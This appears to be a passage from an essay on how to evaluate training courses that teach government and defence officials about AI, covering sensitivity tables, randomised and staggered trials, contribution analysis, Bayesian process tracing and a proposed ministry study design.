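With an average this low, about 29 percent of programmes like this one would produce no lasting change by chance, if the officials' decisions are independent. An evaluator who studied one of those could wrongly conclude that the course was useless.

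Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change to the example | Net risk-reducing decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Every official retains the lesson | 1.0 |
| Every change lasts | 1.0 |
| 20% decide differently, instead of 10% | 1.0 |
| 20% meet a relevant decision, instead of 5% | 2.0 |
| 60% of changes lower risk, instead of 70% | 0.25 |
| 50% of changes lower risk | 0 |
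| 40% of changes lower risk | −0.25 |
| 70% lower risk, but each harmful change does three times as much | −0.25 |

Better teaching can at most double the share of officials who retain the lesson, since that share starts at 50 percent. Choosing officials who are likely to face a relevant decision can help much more. If half the people on a course will face one, training 100 people changes as many decisions as training 1,000 in the original example. Organisers might therefore learn more from a list of next year's contracts, which could help them find these officials, than from another survey of how much people enjoyed the course.

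The share of changes that lower risk is the most important input, because it determines whether the programme does good or harm. Researchers also know less about it than about any other input.

The total is not a reliable forecast. If retention and lasting change could each be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, and the other two shares anywhere from 2 to 20 percent, the number of changed decisions ranges from 0.025 to 22.5, a 900-fold difference. The calculation also treats all decisions as equally important, although Kennedy's order to put locks on nuclear weapons probably mattered more than hundreds of good contract clauses.

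### Evidence for each premise

Each of the seven premises needs its own kind of evidence, and each could turn out to be false.

| Premise | Evidence to collect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaches the official | Attendance records; outside experts' review of the material | People with authority send their deputies, or the material is wrong |
| Understanding improves and lasts | Knowledge tests before the course and 6 and 12 months after it | After 6 months, trained officials score no better than untrained ones |
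| Judgement changes | Exercises with both good and bad AI advice; wargames | Trained officials become more suspicious of good and bad advice alike |
| A relevant decision arises in time | Job records and lists of planned contracts | Most officials change jobs before they face one |
| The decision differs from the counterfactual | Randomised or staggered training; blind scoring of documents | Both groups write equally good contracts and test plans |
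| Somebody carries it out | Audits, interviews and archives | Superiors waive the new clauses, or nobody runs the retests |
| Risk falls | Studies of whether the new practice catches dangerous faults; games that include rivals' reactions | Trained officials rush deployment or support sabotage |

Knowledge tests should use new questions each time, so that people can't just remember the answers. Some questions should be about models released after the course, because officials will eventually have to judge systems the course didn't cover.

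### Comparing trained and untrained officials

An agency that has to train everyone can still compare trained and untrained officials fairly by drawing lots to decide who goes first. Those still waiting to take the course are the comparison group. American agencies could do this with their new AI curriculum, since they can't teach the whole workforce at once. It would be better to draw lots for offices than for individuals, because trained officials may pass on what they learned to colleagues in their office.

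A programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration has already randomised which members of the US Congress it helps. Its organisers ask what legislators are working on, such as the opioid crisis, and introduce them to researchers who study it. Legislators chosen for this help introduced 23 percent more bills that referred to research evidence, according to Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024). Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* reports that their offices also came to place 7 percent more value on using evidence to understand problems, which is the kind of conceptual influence that Weiss thought was most common.

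The bills are a better measure than the offices' opinions because anyone can read them. But a bill that cites research can still be bad, and most bills never become law. In a similar trial about AI, evaluators could check bills for a workable testing requirement instead of the word "evidence".

A test of AI training could borrow two methods from the Pakistani trial of teaching officials about cause and effect. First, Mehmood and colleagues asked officials how much they would pay for different kinds of evidence. Trained officials were willing to spend 300 percent more public money on randomised trials and 50 percent less on correlational data, while their demand for advice from senior bureaucrats didn't change. An AI version could give acquisition officers an imaginary budget and let them choose between an independent test and the supplier's own benchmark results. Second, the researchers checked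 outcomes that the training shouldn't have affected, such as teamwork scores, and found no change. If those had improved, the trained group might simply have been trying harder.

*Training Policymakers in Soft and Hard Skills* (Mehmood, 2022) reports that a year after the training, the officials were twice as likely to choose policies backed by trial evidence in their official duties and had tripled the funding for them. This would be much stronger evidence than the deworming exercise because it concerns real work, but it comes from a conference abstract and should be treated with some caution. Mehmood and colleagues also registered the experiments in December 2022, 16 months after writing a draft with results, so the registration can't rule out that they picked the outcomes that looked best. A second experiment may help settle the matter. By January 2023, they had collected data on 230 tax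 officers, half of them trained, but hadn't yet analysed it.

Wargames need a lot of people because each team counts as only one observation. Suppose researchers want to test whether training makes teams ask for evidence that an AI incident was an accident before they retaliate. If 30 percent of untrained teams and 70 percent of trained teams ask, researchers need 21 teams in each group, according to the formula. With five people per team, that is 210 people, about as many as took part in the largest of the wargame studies described earlier. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more people. Researchers should use wargames to look for large changes in behaviour and quicker exercises to look for small ones.

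Contracts, test plans and memoranda show what officials do at work. Scorers should judge them without knowing who wrote them or whether the writer was trained. Trained officials may still reveal themselves by using phrases from the course, so the scoring sheet should cover substance, such as whether the supplier must give notice of each update, and give no credit for vocabulary. At least two people should score each document so that researchers can see how often they disagree.

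### Tracing a single decision

Randomised trials work badly for decisions that happen only once. Evaluators have developed other methods for these cases, including contribution analysis. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 guide by the evaluator John Mayne for an initiative on learning in agricultural research, divides it into six steps:

1. State the question about cause and effect, and how certain the answer needs to be.
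2. Write down the theory of change and what could go wrong at each step.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Put together an account of what the programme contributed, and look for its weak points.
5. Collect new evidence about those weak points.
6. Revise the account, and repeat the process if it is still weak.

Mayne thinks it is reasonable to conclude that a programme made a difference if the theory behind it is plausible, the programme did what it planned, the expected results followed in order, and the evaluator has taken other influences into account. This is a lower standard than showing that the programme was the only cause, which a briefing would rarely be.

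ILAC also suggests a way to avoid measuring the final outcome. In a vaccination programme, an evaluator can stop after confirming that people received the vaccine, because earlier studies have shown that it works. An evaluator of an AI course could stop at a signed contract that requires testing, if engineers had shown that such testing catches dangerous faults. But this works only where such research exists. Nobody has shown that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project makes war less likely, so an official's support for that policy can't count as a success or a failure yet.

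A determined organiser could still complete the six steps using only favourable evidence. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne try to make the method stricter by combining it with process tracing. In process tracing, a researcher investigates how one outcome came about by asking what traces each possible explanation would have left and then looking for them.

The invented procurement official refused to approve untested radar software after taking a course. The course might have caused the refusal, but the ministry's testing office might already have objected, or the ministry might have run out of money and needed an excuse for a delay. An email from before the course showing that the official had already decided to refuse would rule out the course as the cause. An attendance record would hardly help, because the official would have attended the course under all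 three explanations. A good investigator looks just as hard for evidence of the other two explanations as for evidence that the course worked.

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the investigator's mind. Suppose she starts with a 30 percent probability that the course caused the refusal. She then finds a note in which the official tells the contractor about the tanks that the program mislabelled in snow. She thinks there was a 60 percent chance of finding such a note if the course caused the refusal. If it didn't, the chance was 10 percent, because the official might have mentioned a memorable example anyway. The new probability is:

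(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72 percent

The note raises the probability so much because it was six times as likely to exist if the course caused the refusal as if it didn't. If she had searched properly and found no note, the probability would have fallen to 0.12 / 0.75, or 16 percent. If the ministry had refused to let her see the files, she would have learned very little, and her estimate should have stayed close to 30 percent.

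Praise from the course's organiser is much weaker evidence. Befani and Mayne point out that people with a stake in a project tend to praise it whether or not it worked. If the organiser would claim credit for the refusal 95 percent of the time when the course caused it and 80 percent of the time when it didn't, the claim raises the probability that the course caused it only from 30 to 34 percent.

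The result depends on the investigator's starting probability. Someone who began at 10 percent would reach only 40 percent after reading the same note. But the two investigators could at least see that they disagree about the starting point, not the note. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) describes Bayesian probability as a possible bridge between qualitative and quantitative research. It is probably best to do the arithmetic for only a few important documents, since the percentages are judgements and a large file would need hundreds. The investigator also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example by treating minutes that merely copy the official's note as new evidence.

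The NSA's 2026 request to pause AI research on breaking encryption would be a good case to trace if the agency released its drafts. The drafts might show whether officials worried more about defending American systems or protecting their own codebreaking.

### What would count against the theory

Supporters of a course should state in advance what evidence would change their minds, and by when. Otherwise, if the course changes no decisions, they can always say that its influence is gradual.

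The general theory would be weakened most if several large trials found that, six months after training, trained officials were no better than untrained ones at telling flawed systems from sound ones. If they did better in exercises but wrote the same contracts as everyone else, the obstacle would probably be incentives or a lack of authority. The training money might then be better spent on testers or a binding rule. If tracing a dozen major decisions showed that officials asked for briefings only after making up their minds, this would suggest that they use briefings mostly to justify their decisions.

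If trained officials became more willing to race a rival or attack its data centres, that would be a more serious problem for the theory, because the teaching would be having an effect but increasing the danger. A single such result might reflect one course's content, but the same result from teachers with different views would be much harder to dismiss.

A small trial that finds no effect provides little evidence about whether one exists. With 50 independent observations per group, researchers would miss a real fall in the error rate from 9 to 4 percent in more than four out of five trials.

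### Secrecy, volunteers and organisers

Secrecy hides both successes and failures, but it may hide some kinds more than others. An official can tell a researcher about an AI course that led to a sensible testing rule, but probably not about one that led to a secret cyberattack. Outsiders could then get an overly favourable impression of what these courses do.

Government auditors can see more than academics can. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for the US Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases in depth at four agencies, including the defence department. Such auditors could score contracts from trained and untrained buyers and publish only the totals. But researchers may struggle to identify whom to study. The GAO has told the defence department to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026,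 but said it needed more money to carry out all the GAO's recommendations. Until it has a reliable list, researchers would do better to sample from the staff who buy and test software.

Volunteers can make a course look better than it is, because people who choose to study AI may already be more careful with it. Volunteering can also distort surveys. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 West Point cadets to take a survey, and only 236 finished it, although they could earn a tiny amount of course credit. Participation was much higher for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, where military schools made the survey part of their core teaching in return for feedback to each student. Other researchers could offer agencies the same deal. Surveying a class, scoring the answers and giving the feedback took only about twenty minutes.

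To account for enthusiasm in the Pakistani study, Mehmood and colleagues let each official choose a high or a low chance of getting the book on cause and effect, then held a lottery. They could then compare winners with losers among both the keen and the reluctant. The same method would be useful for testing AI courses, since the reluctant officials may be the ones who sign the contracts.

Organisers want their programmes to continue, so they have reason to count attendance and quote grateful participants. They may also keep quiet about trials that fail. If 20 useless courses each ran an honest trial, on average one would appear to work by chance, and it might be the only one the public hears about. Funders could reduce this problem by paying a separate team to evaluate the course and requiring it to publish the result, whatever it is. The evaluators should also keep the test questions from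 the teachers, who might otherwise teach the answers.

### A study that a defence ministry could run

A ministry could start with 480 people who write requirements, buy software or test it, in 48 offices of ten. It would choose 24 offices by lottery to take a two-day AI course. The other 24 would take an equally long course on something unrelated, such as negotiating prices, and get the AI course a year later. This would help to separate the effect of learning about AI from the effect of attending a course.

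Six months later, everyone would review ten files from imaginary suppliers as part of an ordinary work assessment. Five would describe systems with a serious flaw, such as an accuracy figure based on 40 test runs, and five would describe sound systems. The researchers would mainly measure the share of flawed systems each group approved. They would also count the sound systems each group rejected, because otherwise an official could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

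Gan warns that simple formulas don't account for problems such as clustered data and dropout. In this study, reviews by the same person will resemble each other, and so will reviews by colleagues. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 between one person's reviews and 0.02 between reviews by different people in the same office. The number of reviews of flawed systems needed per group then rises by a factor of 1 + (4 × 0.2) + (45 × 0.02) = 2.7, from 378 to about 1,020. Each office supplies 50, so 21 offices per group would be enough. Using 24 would allow for about an eighth of the staff to drop out. A study of this size could detect a fall in wrong approvals from 9 to 4 percent. If untrained staff approve 40 percent of flawed systems, which seems more likely, it could detect a fall to 30 percent.

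Just before the second group takes the AI course, scorers with security clearances would judge both groups' real contracts and test plans without knowing who wrote them. There may be too few important contracts and plans for statistical analysis. If only 5 percent of staff face a relevant decision, each group will have just 12 such people. The researchers should therefore trace each of these decisions, starting with interviews while memories are fresh. Before mentioning the course, they should ask the official why he or she made the decision. They should return a year later to see whether anyone still follows the new clauses.

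A separate wargame at a staff college could test whether training raises the risk. Forty-two teams of five, half of them trained, would receive an ambiguous report that a rival is stockpiling advanced chips. Researchers would record whether each team looks for an innocent explanation and whether it recommends sabotage.

The ministry should publish the plan before the lottery, including the result that would make it cancel the course. A reasonable rule would be to cancel if the six-month results rule out the improvement the study was designed to detect, or if trained staff reject many more sound systems without catching more flawed ones. The ministry would then know whether to cancel six months before it was due to teach the other 240 people.
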